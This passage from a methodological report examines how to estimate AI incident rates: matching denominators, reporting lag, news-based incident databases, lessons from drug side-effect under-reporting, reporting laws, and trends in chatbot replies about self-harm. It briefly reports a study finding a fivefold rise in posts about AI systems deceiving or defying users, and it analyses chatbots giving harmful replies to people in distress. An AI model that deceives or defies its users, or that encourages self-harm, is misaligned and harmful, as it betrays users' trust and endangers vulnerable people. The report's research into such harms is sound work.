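That is 5.1 million people, about 50 times as many. For something like a mental health crisis, the true figure is probably between these two, because a crisis tends to last more than a week but less than a year. If each crisis lasted ten weeks on average and nobody had two, about a tenth of the 100,000 would be new each week, and about 0.6% of users (0.1% + 51 × 0.01%) would be affected over the year. *Measures of Risk* makes the general point that prevalence depends on both how often a condition begins and how long it lasts.

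A company can understate the problem by quoting the weekly share as if it included everyone the problem ever affects. A critic can multiply the weekly number by 52 and announce 5.2 million people, when the same 100,000 people may have been counted every week. Mengesha and colleagues admit that their scaling from weeks to months may count long conversations more than once.

A death total built up over several years needs a denominator that covers the same years, and Altman's "almost a billion" didn't cover them. One solution is to count user-years, where each weekly user adds one user-year for every year of use. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT at 300 million weekly users in January 2025. Drawing straight lines from their January 2024 figure to this one, and on to December 2025, gives roughly 800 million user-years over the two years. This is close to Altman's number, so using his number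 instead makes little difference to the death rate here. For a product that had a steady billion users for three years, dividing the three-year death total by one billion would triple the apparent annual death rate.

### Reports that arrive late

Abraham and colleagues list reporting lag among the things that distort incident counts. If use is growing, a lag makes the product look safer than it is. Suppose that the number of users doubles every year and each incident becomes public six months after it happens. Today's reports then come from the users of six months ago, who were fewer than today's by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Dividing today's reports by today's users gives 1 ÷ 1.41, or 71%, of the true rate. In general,

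apparent rate ÷ true rate = 1 ÷ g^L

where g is the factor by which use grows in a year and L is the delay in years. With yearly doubling, a delay of one year halves the apparent rate, and a delay of two years, which is plausible for a lawsuit, cuts it to a quarter. If use were halving every year instead, a six-month delay would make the product look 41% more dangerous than it was.

The error shrinks when growth slows. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold in the 23 months to December 2025, so with a six-month delay the apparent rate would have been about 62% of the true one. Growth has since slowed. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report from December 2026, gives more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February. At that pace, the same delay would put the apparent rate at about 83% of the true one. The apparent rate could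 therefore have risen by a third between the two periods with no change in the chatbot.

Epidemiologists face the same mismatch. In 2002 the United States recorded 802 deaths from tuberculosis and 15,075 new cases, but *Measures of Risk* points out that many of those who died had probably caught the disease years earlier. For AI incidents, analysts can fix this by assigning each incident to the date it happened and dividing by use at that time. Rates for the most recent months will then be too low until the late reports arrive, so analysts should leave those months out or mark them as incomplete.

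### Windows picked afterwards and versions pooled together

Someone who chooses the time window after seeing the data can usually find one that supports their case. If a product causes an average of one incident a month and its level of danger never changes, the Poisson formula gives any particular month a 37% chance of having no incidents. But a year has a 99.6% chance of including at least one such month, which the company could report. A critic could point to a month with three or more incidents in 63% of years.

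A long, fixed window such as a calendar year avoids most of this, but it can hide changes within the window. Mengesha and colleagues say that their method, which compares one year with the next, cannot detect a spike that reverses within the year.

The definition of an incident must also stay the same across the window. Meta reported in early 2025 that the prevalence of violating content on its platforms was largely unchanged for most problem areas, although it had relaxed its rules that January. The digital-rights group SMEX objected that Meta was measuring prevalence under the looser rules. Posts that would have counted in December might no longer count in February, so the stable figure could not show that users saw no more harmful material than before.

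Pooling versions causes a similar problem, because "ChatGPT" in January and "ChatGPT" in December can be different models. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published tests on difficult conversations about self-harm that the default model responded badly about 60% of the time through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The average over the 12 months of 2025 is about 40%, which is five times the rate for the model people were using in December and well below the rate for the one they were using in June.

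A pooled rate can also hide a new version that is worse than the old one. Suppose that 19 billion of the invented chatbot's 20 billion conversations used the old version, with 76 incidents, and the remaining billion used a new version, with 24. The old version had 4 incidents per billion conversations and the new one had 24. The pooled rate is 5, so the product appears to have become only slightly worse, even though the new version's rate is six times the old one's.

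### A test for a defensible denominator

A defensible denominator covers the same people, places, versions and dates as the numerator, and it grows when the opportunity for harm grows. Careful wording helps meet the first requirement. Mengesha and colleagues recommend stating, before any counting, who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. For example, among American adults who discussed suicide with version 2 of a chatbot, how many attempted suicide in 2026? *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats exposure as part of the claim rather than a correction to make afterwards.

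Limiting the denominator to users in one country can change a rate several times over. Mengesha and colleagues put the American share of ChatGPT's users at about 18%. If all nine deaths in DogeDesigner's count were American, the matching denominator would be about 180 million users rather than Altman's figure of one billion, and the rate would rise from 0.9 to 5 deaths per 100 million users.

A rate can also make a product look more dangerous than it is if it counts harm to people whose use is missing from the denominator. The best-known study of ChatGPT use left out business accounts, logged-out users and everyone under 18, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Dividing all reported deaths by the messages in that study would include teenagers' deaths but not their messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which the company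 updates regularly, relies on self-reported ages and covers only individual plans, so it would be a poor match for harms that happen through an employer's account.

A denominator meets the growth requirement if it would double when the opportunities for harm double. The number of Fortune 500 companies using hiring software fails this test because it can't rise much above 99% of those companies, however many applicants the software screens. Mengesha and colleagues find the same weakness in their own estimate for fraud with cloned voices. They could measure the number of people who might be targeted but not the number whom fraudsters tried to deceive, and only the second number grows with the number of attacks.

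A composite measure of use can pass this check and still be unsuitable as the denominator of a rate. The usage index of Trout and colleagues combines monthly and weekly users, the volume of text that models process, and developers' spending on model access. They use it to support the claim that use is growing faster than incidents, which it can do, but it can't be used to state anyone's risk because it has no meaningful unit.

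Most of the data that would pass the test are in company logs. Lin and colleagues point out that the developer often has both the most complete record of exposure and an interest in the result. They accept that a good evaluation may need the company's data, and ask the company to disclose its definitions and assumptions so that outsiders can check the analysis and, where possible, repeat it.

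## Incidents that reach the public record

Most people who count harms from AI have no access to company logs, so they rely on what becomes public through news stories, lawsuits and complaints to regulators. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route from a harm to an entry in a public database as a funnel with six filters. The reporting share is the fraction of incidents that get through all six.

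### Six filters

An invented case shows what each filter can screen out. A man with epilepsy asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his tablets. It says he can, and two weeks later he has a seizure and is hospitalized.

An incident reaches the public record only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that an AI system contributed, and makes a record that survives. Suppose a man with epilepsy has a seizure after an AI system tells him to stop taking his medication. A seizure is hard to miss, but if the harm had been a month of poor sleep, only he would have noticed. His doctors will probably ask whether he took his tablets, but they may not ask who told him to stop, and people with epilepsy also have seizures for other reasons. The hospital's notes may mention only that he stopped his medication, and he may have deleted the conversation.

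To be disclosed, the record must reach someone who reports it. The man could go to a journalist, a lawyer or a regulator, but he may be embarrassed, or an editor may not find the story interesting. The database must then capture the report, which is less likely if it appears only in a regional newspaper in Portuguese. The report must also fall within the database's scope. An article about medical advice from chatbots in general, with one line about the man, may not count as an incident.

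Mengesha and colleagues do not estimate how many incidents pass each filter, so the table uses invented rates for three kinds of harm. Each rate applies only to the incidents that passed the earlier filters, so multiplying the six rates for one kind of harm gives its reporting share.

| Filter | Suicide of an American teenager after long chats | Seizure after bad medical advice | Loan refused by a biased credit model |
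|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 80% | 10% |
| Attribution to AI | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Recording | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Capture | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Scope | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Reporting share | 13% | 0.36% | 0.004% |
| Entries per 10,000 incidents | 1,300 | 36 | 0.4 |

Four of the six filters in the suicide column let through at least 80% of cases, but the database still misses seven out of eight deaths. The pass rates multiply, so if every filter let through 70% of incidents, only 12% would pass all six. Differences between harms multiply too. If suicides and seizures were equally common, the database would contain 36 times as many suicides as seizures, and probably no refused loans.

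Mengesha and colleagues use a loan example to illustrate a harm that is unlikely to enter the public record. A credit-scoring model outside the English-speaking world penalises people in certain postcodes, nobody affected can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. They rate a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on American social media and a fatal crash that a regulator investigates as highly likely to be recorded. They place cases of algorithmic bias that surface through the courts in between, along with incidents linked to terrorism, which governments may keep quiet.

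### Two databases built from news

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports they have read. By 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Mengesha and colleagues learned from correspondence with contributors that most submit articles they come across, while some also set up keyword alerts or search actively. Human editors then decide what counts as a separate incident. Which of the world's AI incidents enter the database therefore depends largely on what a hundred or so people read.

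People can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database only if somebody has already published a report of it. According to the database's own analysis of AI journalism, political bias, conflicts of interest and a sense of what readers want may all affect which incidents news outlets report.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies on software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The larger model then classifies each article, and the event's label changes if most of its articles are classified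 differently. About 1,000 AI-related events go through this process each day. The OECD gives two different figures, 10 and 30, for the average number of incidents and hazards identified daily.

The two methods produce very different totals. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. Some of the gap comes from differences in definition, although some of these differences narrow it. The AI Incident Database counts alleged harms and near misses as incidents, while the OECD would count a near miss as a hazard.

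Duplicates also inflate incident counts. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that it is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. A death, the lawsuit a year later and the eventual verdict can therefore be counted as three incidents. The monitor also includes some articles about general trends. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for Americans harmed after discussing suicide or self-harm with chatbots, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one separate case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

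The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques with language models, and has been reclassifying earlier entries since. Until it finishes, a trend line that crosses that date combines counts produced by two different methods.

Both databases draw on much of the same news, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. They over-represent sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking individuals who can make themselves heard, and under-represent harms that are slow, spread thinly over many people or hard to trace to a machine. Mengesha and colleagues think under-reporting is so severe that even a database with duplicates gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms. That is plausible for the total number of incidents, but it does not help with trends, because duplication and coverage can both change from year to year.

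One way to allow for growing press interest is to divide incidents by the volume of AI news. The OECD does this on the monitor's website and notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. But the number of articles is a poor measure of people's exposure to AI. If coverage of product launches and share prices triples the amount of AI news, the share devoted to incidents falls even if the number of people harmed stays the same. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares 14 themes, such as privacy and child safety, and finds that some take up a growing share of the coverage while others fluctuate or decline. A theme can lose share simply because journalists have become more interested in another one.

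### Driverless cars as a test of the news record

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year, and penalizes those that don't. Researchers can use these filings to check how well a database built from news reports tracks actual events. Abraham and colleagues did this for the AI Incident Database, and the resulting criticism comes partly from Sean McGregor, who created the database.

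The database contained 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, described in 565 reports. California had 793 collision filings. Even if all 75 incidents had been collisions that belonged in California's files, the news record would have covered fewer than one in ten of the collisions filed. The actual share is smaller, because the 75 include Teslas under a driver's supervision, incidents outside California, and one incident concerning the navigation app Waze and a wildfire.

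Abraham and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the two records rise and fall together. They placed each month in one of six phases, based on how its incident count compared with the average and whether the count was growing. The phases include no recorded incidents, rapid expansion, and an "endemic" state in which a harm persists at a stable level, with or without effective countermeasures. They did this separately for the news record and the state's filings, over the period both covered.

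The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%, given how often each phase occurred in each record. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the gain over chance with the largest gain possible:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Much of this result comes from gaps in the news record, which had no incident in 54% of the months. The state's filings had incidents in every month, so the two could not have agreed in more than 46% of months. Even in the months when the news record had an incident, the phases matched only about a third of the time.

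The value of 0.062 deserves little weight on its own. It depends on where the researchers drew the lines between phases, and moving one threshold for the news record reclassified 26 months. They also describe the common period as 85 months long, although the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74. A simpler comparison that doesn't use phases supports the same conclusion. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 means they move in perfect step. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which chance could easily produce, so late reporting does not explain the mismatch.

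Reports arrived a mean of 170 days after the incident. The delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports pulls up the mean. They also studied deepfakes, for which the median delay since 2021 was one day and the mean was 17 days. An analyst therefore cannot correct for late reports of one kind of harm using delays measured for another.

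The news record failed most clearly in the case of Cruise, one of the two main operators in California until October 2023, when it suspended its service after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collision filings dropped from six to eight a month to almost none. But the average number of incidents in the AI Incident Database was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because the affair attracted so much coverage. The increase was within the range of chance, but nobody could have learned from these counts that a major source of collisions had left the roads.

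Abraham and colleagues then read the reports instead of counting them. They left out Teslas and small trials outside California, and identified three turning points in the state: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's first in June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They conclude that a panel of experts could find information in such a database that statistics miss. This is encouraging, but they already knew the outcome when they read the reports. They also accept that the turning points mark changes in which companies had cars on the road, and therefore in exposure, rather than in how dangerous each car was.

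Dividing incidents reported in the news by miles driven did not give a reliable measure of safety. From December 2020 to November 2024, a database of news reports listed 39 autonomous-vehicle incidents, and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate seemed to decline over those years, but the decline could be chance. The incidents also came from several states and the miles only from California, so the two counts do not cover the same driving.

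### What drug regulators learned about missing reports

Medicine has relied on voluntary reports of adverse drug reactions for decades, and researchers have measured how many reactions go unreported. They monitor a group of patients, record every adverse reaction, and check how many were reported to the authorities. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%.

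Multiplying every count by 17 would not reliably correct for this, because the share of reactions that went unreported varied between studies. In the middle half of the studies it ranged from 82% to 98%, so a hundred reports could stand for anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 real reactions. A quarter of the studies fell below that range and a quarter above it.

Serious harms often go unreported too. In general practice studies that separated out more serious drug reactions, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 80% of them went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was 95%. In studies that looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, it was 85%.

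The share of cases that get reported can differ widely, even between similar conditions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian hospital, staff reported 72% of severe skin reactions to drugs. If the same number of patients were harmed in each place, a comparison of raw reports would make a hospital like the Australian one look 18 times as dangerous as Canada.

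Nobody has done a comparable study of chatbots, and the figures from medicine do not transfer directly. Doctors have training in recognising side effects and an official form for reporting them, while a chatbot user's family has neither. But journalists take far more interest in a death linked to ChatGPT than in a minor drug side effect, such as a rash from an antibiotic. The share of AI harms that gets reported could be higher or lower than 6%, and is probably highest for deaths.

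In March 2026 the FDA moved its side-effect reports to a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, and kept its warning that the reports cannot be used to calculate rates. Visitors must also acknowledge a notice before seeing the data. According to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, the notice says that the data alone cannot establish a rate, show whether a rate has changed or compare the rates of two products. The notice, as quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that people may not report side effects and that nobody knows how often patients use the drugs.

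People who cite AI incident counts commonly use them for all three of these purposes. The FDA has a professional reporting network and was receiving close to a million new reports a year by 2014, but it still regards such uses as unsound. It keeps the database because the reports can reveal an unsuspected danger, which researchers can then study in other ways.

### Do reports surge after a launch or a warning?

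An under-reported count can still reveal a trend if the share of incidents that get reported stays constant. Drug researchers have long suspected that this share changes over time. In 1984 J.C.P. Weber described how reports of side effects from a class of painkillers in the United Kingdom rose for about two years after a drug's approval and then fell. Under British guidelines at the time, doctors were to watch new drugs with special care for two years, which may well have produced the peak. Weber also observed that only reports of mild reactions fell, while reports of serious ones such as perforated ulcers stayed fairly constant from year to year.

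Many later articles treated this "Weber effect" as a general law. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) tested it on 62 drugs approved in the United States between 2006 and 2010, using 334,984 reports. Reports typically increased for the first three quarters after approval and then stayed roughly level. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a later decline, only six showed one.

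A level count does not necessarily mean a constant reporting share. The number of patients taking a new drug often grows for years, and if reports stay level while use grows, reports per patient fall. Hoffman and colleagues could not examine this because they had no data on use, but they cite a study that did adjust for use and also found no Weber effect. Newer evidence is mixed. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a study of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy in the European Union, found the two-year peak for only one of them. The study notes that the decline after that peak may have happened because patients switched to another treatment.

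Publicity is the other suspected cause of surges in reports. *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* distinguishes a notoriety effect, in which people report a side effect more often once it has attracted attention, from a ripple effect, in which reports also increase for similar drugs.

*Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014), the largest test of whether official warnings increase reports, found no general surge. It examined 100 drugs with FDA alerts. For 43 of them, it also used a sham alert dated five quarters before the real one, to estimate how much reports would have changed anyway. Over the following two quarters, reports rose by at least 50% for seven drugs after the real alert and for seven after the sham one. The median change was 1% after real alerts and 9% after sham ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

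A weakness of this design is that the year after a sham alert is the year just before the real one. If the FDA tends to issue alerts when reports are climbing, the climb falls in the comparison period and makes the sham alerts appear to increase reporting. One result fits this explanation, since reports of the specific side effects named in the alerts rose by a median of 59% in the year after a sham alert and fell by 5% in the year after a real one. Real alerts may also have led doctors to prescribe less of the drug, which would reduce the number of reactions and hide any increase in the share that people report.

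Most of the researchers behind both 2014 studies worked for AdverseEvents, Inc. The company had a platform for mining these same FDA reports, so it had an interest in their reliability. The two studies remain the broadest of their kind, but Hoffman and colleagues themselves list many narrower studies that did find surges. Reports of severe muscle breakdown linked to statins rose sharply after the FDA issued an alert about one statin, cerivastatin. In an Italian study, three out of four regulatory warnings led to more reports. In Australia, reports linking a sleeping drug to amnesia and sleepwalking-type behaviour increased after media publicity.

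The evidence suggests that routine notices to doctors usually have little effect, but frightening stories that reach the general public can have a large one. Harms from chatbots become public mainly through such stories.

### Publicity and habit

News coverage can help an incident pass several filters at once. When a lawsuit against a chatbot company is in the headlines, a mother who reads about it may look through her son's phone, which makes attribution more likely. She may then call a lawyer or a reporter, which makes disclosure more likely. Familiarity has the opposite effect, because people stop thinking of a familiar product as a possible cause and editors no longer consider another similar case to be news.

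The invented seizures show how large these swings can be. At first, 36 out of 10,000 reach the database. A famous lawsuit then doubles attribution from 20% to 40% and triples disclosure from 10% to 30%, so six times as many get in, or 216 out of 10,000. A few years later, people still know that chatbots can give bad medical advice, so attribution stays at 40%, but only 2% of cases interest a journalist, and the number falls to 14. Even if there were twice as many seizures by then, the database would gain only 29 entries, fewer than before the lawsuit. The entries would suggest a crisis followed by a recovery, even though the number of people harmed never fell.

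People also have limited attention for reporting incidents. According to *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, reports about medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in German children fell between 2021 and 2022, possibly because people were busy reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines. Reports had risen between 2017 and 2018, probably because a new law required companies to forward non-serious reactions as well. Neither change shows how safe the medicines were. Similarly, a year dominated by stories about AI and elections might bring fewer reports of people harmed by an AI's medical advice.

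Abraham and colleagues tried to measure the effect of attention on 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025. In their statistical model, a typical rise in Google searches for "deepfake" was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, but with so few incidents the result could be due to chance. The model also needed a measure of exposure. Lacking a better one, they used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, measured in stars. After these adjustments, the risk seemed to jump in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts rose sharply. This finding assumes that GitHub stars track the number of deepfakes people make, which nobody has checked.

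An incident database can also generate publicity that leads to more reports. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later *The Guardian* ran an article whose headline cited a "study" for the finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. The article may have made readers more alert to deepfake fraud, and some may have reported cases that later entered the same database.

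Weber's observation about serious reactions suggests that a narrower count might show trends more reliably. If the reports that fluctuate are mostly about minor harm, a count limited to deaths and hospital admissions should be steadier than a count of all reports. It would still miss most cases, but it could show a trend as long as the share of cases reported stayed constant. However, serious AI harms are also the ones that attract lawsuits and headlines, so it is uncertain whether the pattern from painkillers would hold for them.

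### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report incidents could make public disclosure depend much less on the press. Such duties exist for AI, but Mengesha and colleagues describe them as narrow and fragmented.

The European Union's AI Act contains two requirements to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires reports to national authorities about incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues think the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily call serious.

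In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced, or "frontier", models. The laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. They would not normally cover a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, the kind of harm Musk and Altman argued about.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Must anyone publish the reports? | Must reports state how much people use the product? |
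|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Depends on severity | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Originally due in August 2026; EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027 | Depends on severity | No | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No | No |
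| California's rules for testing driverless cars | In force | 10 days | Available to researchers | Yes, yearly mileage |

These laws will do little for public incident rates, as the two columns on the right show. European authorities investigate reports one at a time and have no duty to combine or publish them. Neither American state law requires companies to make their reports public, although California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate without a figure for how much the products are used. The AI Act requires some companies to keep collecting and analysing data on their products after release, but as Mengesha and colleagues point out, neither the Act nor its accompanying code of practice specifies a method of analysis.

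California's rules for driverless cars show that a regulator can ask for both the numerator and the denominator of a rate. Mileage is easy to define, however, and a denominator for a chatbot is much harder to choose, as the previous section showed. Abraham and colleagues would start with the numerator. They propose extending Article 73 to incidents of every type, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest, and protecting companies from liability when they disclose near misses. They also want better data on exposure.

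Mandatory reporting works well for driverless cars partly because the company will almost certainly notice a collision. A chatbot company can report only the harms it knows about, and the man with epilepsy may never have told the chatbot that he was in hospital. If a law raised disclosure of the invented seizures from 10% to 100%, the reporting share would increase tenfold but only to 3.6%, because most cases would already have been lost at the attribution and recording filters.

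## Estimates that set reported harm against growth in use

A count that misses most incidents can still show a trend if it misses the same fraction every year. Researchers have used versions of this idea to compare growth in AI harm with growth in AI use. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the rate of harmful chatbot replies about self-harm per conversation roughly halved between 2024 and 2025, and Trout and colleagues find an even steeper fall in incidents relative to use. By contrast, a study of posts on X found a nearly fivefold rise in reports of AI systems deceiving or defying their users.

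### When missing reports cancel out

Because a reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the reporting share, dividing one year's reported rate by the previous year's gives

change in reported rate = change in harm per unit of exposure × change in reporting share

where each change is the later value divided by the earlier one. If the reporting share stays constant, its change is 1 and it drops out, so nobody needs to know what the share is. An error in the denominator cancels in the same way if it is always the same proportion of the true figure. Mengesha and colleagues therefore put more trust in the direction of a trend than in an estimate of harm or exposure for a single year, provided that the method of measurement stays fixed.

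Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations and 50 reported incidents in one year, then 300 million conversations and 75 reported incidents in the next. The reported rate halves, from 0.5 to 0.25 per million conversations. The table shows what could have happened to the true rate. All the numbers are invented.

| Reporting share, year 1 | Reporting share, year 2 | True rate per million, year 1 | True rate per million, year 2 | What happened to the danger |
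|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5 | 2.5 | Halved |
| 2% | 2% | 25 | 12.5 | Halved |
| 10% | 5% | 5 | 5 | No change |
| 10% | 2% | 5 | 12.5 | Rose 2.5 times |
| 10% | 20% | 5 | 1.25 | Fell by three-quarters |

In the top two rows, the reporting share is constant, so the reported trend is correct even though the rates differ by a factor of five. In the third row, journalists have lost interest and half as many cases become public, so an unchanged product looks twice as safe. A fall in the reported rate is therefore only as convincing as the claim that attention did not fall by as much. That claim is easier to judge than the reporting share, but a single famous lawsuit can change attention severalfold.

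The overall share of harm that gets reported can also change while reporting habits stay the same. Suppose the press reports 20% of deaths and 1% of lesser injuries. A year with 100 deaths and 1,000 lesser injuries would produce 30 reports. If the next year had 50 deaths and 2,000 lesser injuries, it would also produce 30 reports, although nearly twice as many people had been harmed.

Late entries can also distort a trend. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and that the delay between event and entry varied widely. Comparing that total with an earlier quarter's would partly measure how quickly editors worked through old cases.

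### A question about chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues begin each analysis with a question in a fixed format, which they call SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe): "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm. The format is based on one that doctors use to frame clinical questions. Analysts can soon tell that a question is too narrow, because few recorded incidents match all of it and many match part of it.

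The estimate for chatbots and self-harm covers conversations between American users and AI chatbots (the subject) in which the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm (the opportunity). The risk event is a chatbot encouraging these thoughts or acts, or failing to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year, and the estimate compares 2024 with 2025. "Harm" here means a bad reply, whether or not it hurts the user, and the estimate does not include deaths or injuries.

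The researchers prefer direct measurements, then combinations of partial sources, then the judgment of experts. If the plausible values span more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate. No company had published the number of conversations they needed, so they combined partial sources:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18% were American, and scaled the result up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
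2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation in any given week. OpenAI had published this figure in October 2025 for ChatGPT users whose messages explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent.
3. They added up the weeks to get the number of relevant conversations in each year.
4. They multiplied the conversations in each month by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's tests of its default model at the time, which fell in two steps from 60% to 8% in the second half of 2025.

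| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful replies per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

On these figures, a user in distress was much less likely to get a harmful reply in 2025, but chatbots gave 1.6 million more such replies because many more people were using them. Mengesha and colleagues call this trend "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per unit of exposure falls. If both were growing, the trend would be "escalating".

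To reflect their uncertainty, they treat each of the four totals as a range. They judge that the true number of harmful replies in each year was probably within a factor of two of their estimate, and the number of conversations within a factor of 1.5. They then draw values from these ranges many times and classify each result. Differences of less than about 5% count as no change, and the method moves some of the probability to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about the direction. The resulting probabilities are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

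### Where the fall comes from

The estimate of harm is the estimate of exposure multiplied by OpenAI's failure percentages. Dividing harm by exposure therefore returns those percentages:

harmful replies ÷ conversations = (conversations × failure share) ÷ conversations = failure share

The 60% for 2024 is OpenAI's test result. The 33% for 2025 is the average of its three results for that year, weighted towards the later months because more people were using chatbots by then. If twice as many users had discussed suicide, both totals would double and the fall per conversation would be the same. Reported incidents, lawsuits and deaths do not affect the estimate. It shows that OpenAI's models did better on OpenAI's tests, but is not separate evidence that users were safer. The same researchers' analysis of driverless cars takes crashes from a federal register and mileage from other sources, so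 the crash rate could have turned out higher.

Mengesha and colleagues also apply the percentages to much more than OpenAI measured. OpenAI tested deliberately challenging conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones may be quite different. ChatGPT was still using models that preceded GPT-4o in early 2024, and OpenAI published no results for those models. The researchers also apply the percentages to every other chatbot.

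This last assumption affects the size of the fall more than its direction. If ChatGPT had 60% of use in 2025 and all other chatbots still failed 60% of the time, the overall failure share would be 44% instead of 33%, and there would be 5.3 million harmful replies instead of 4 million. The fall would disappear only if every other chatbot had failed in every relevant conversation. If OpenAI's results hold for real ChatGPT conversations, harmful replies very probably became less common per conversation.

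Any error in the estimated number of conversations carries over to the number of harmful replies, and it cancels when one is divided by the other. The stated probabilities leave out this link because the simulation draws harm and exposure independently. Including it while keeping the same ranges raises the probability of "mitigating" to about 80% and lowers that of "escalating" to about 5%. These figures still assume that OpenAI's tests are a fair guide to real conversations.

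The estimate of total harm depends on the number of users, which looks too high. According to the same paper, there were 243 million weekly users in December 2025, almost as many as the 249 million American adults who use the internet. The method probably counts people more than once if they use several chatbots, which would exaggerate the growth in harmful replies.

On the paper's assumptions, the total number of harmful replies was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but by the end of 2025 the weekly number had fallen back to about its January 2024 level. It would have risen from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to about 150,000 by July 2025, then dropped to 29,000 by December as OpenAI's newer models replaced the old one.

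Incident databases offer a rough independent check. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching cases and found two for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 concerned individual people. Three described safety tests and three were general accounts, including one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Counting everyone mentioned in these entries gave between 10,014 and 110,025 harms for 2025. Taken literally, these totals would mean that harms rose at least 5,000-fold from 2024.

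The individual cases in the AI Incident Database tripled, from two to six in 2025, and so did the cleaned count from the OECD's monitor. Relevant conversations also tripled, so the two counts suggest no change in harm per conversation. But they are too small to contradict the estimate. If the expected number of cases had grown only 1.7 times, like the harmful replies, there would still be about a 37% chance of at least six of the eight cases falling in 2025.

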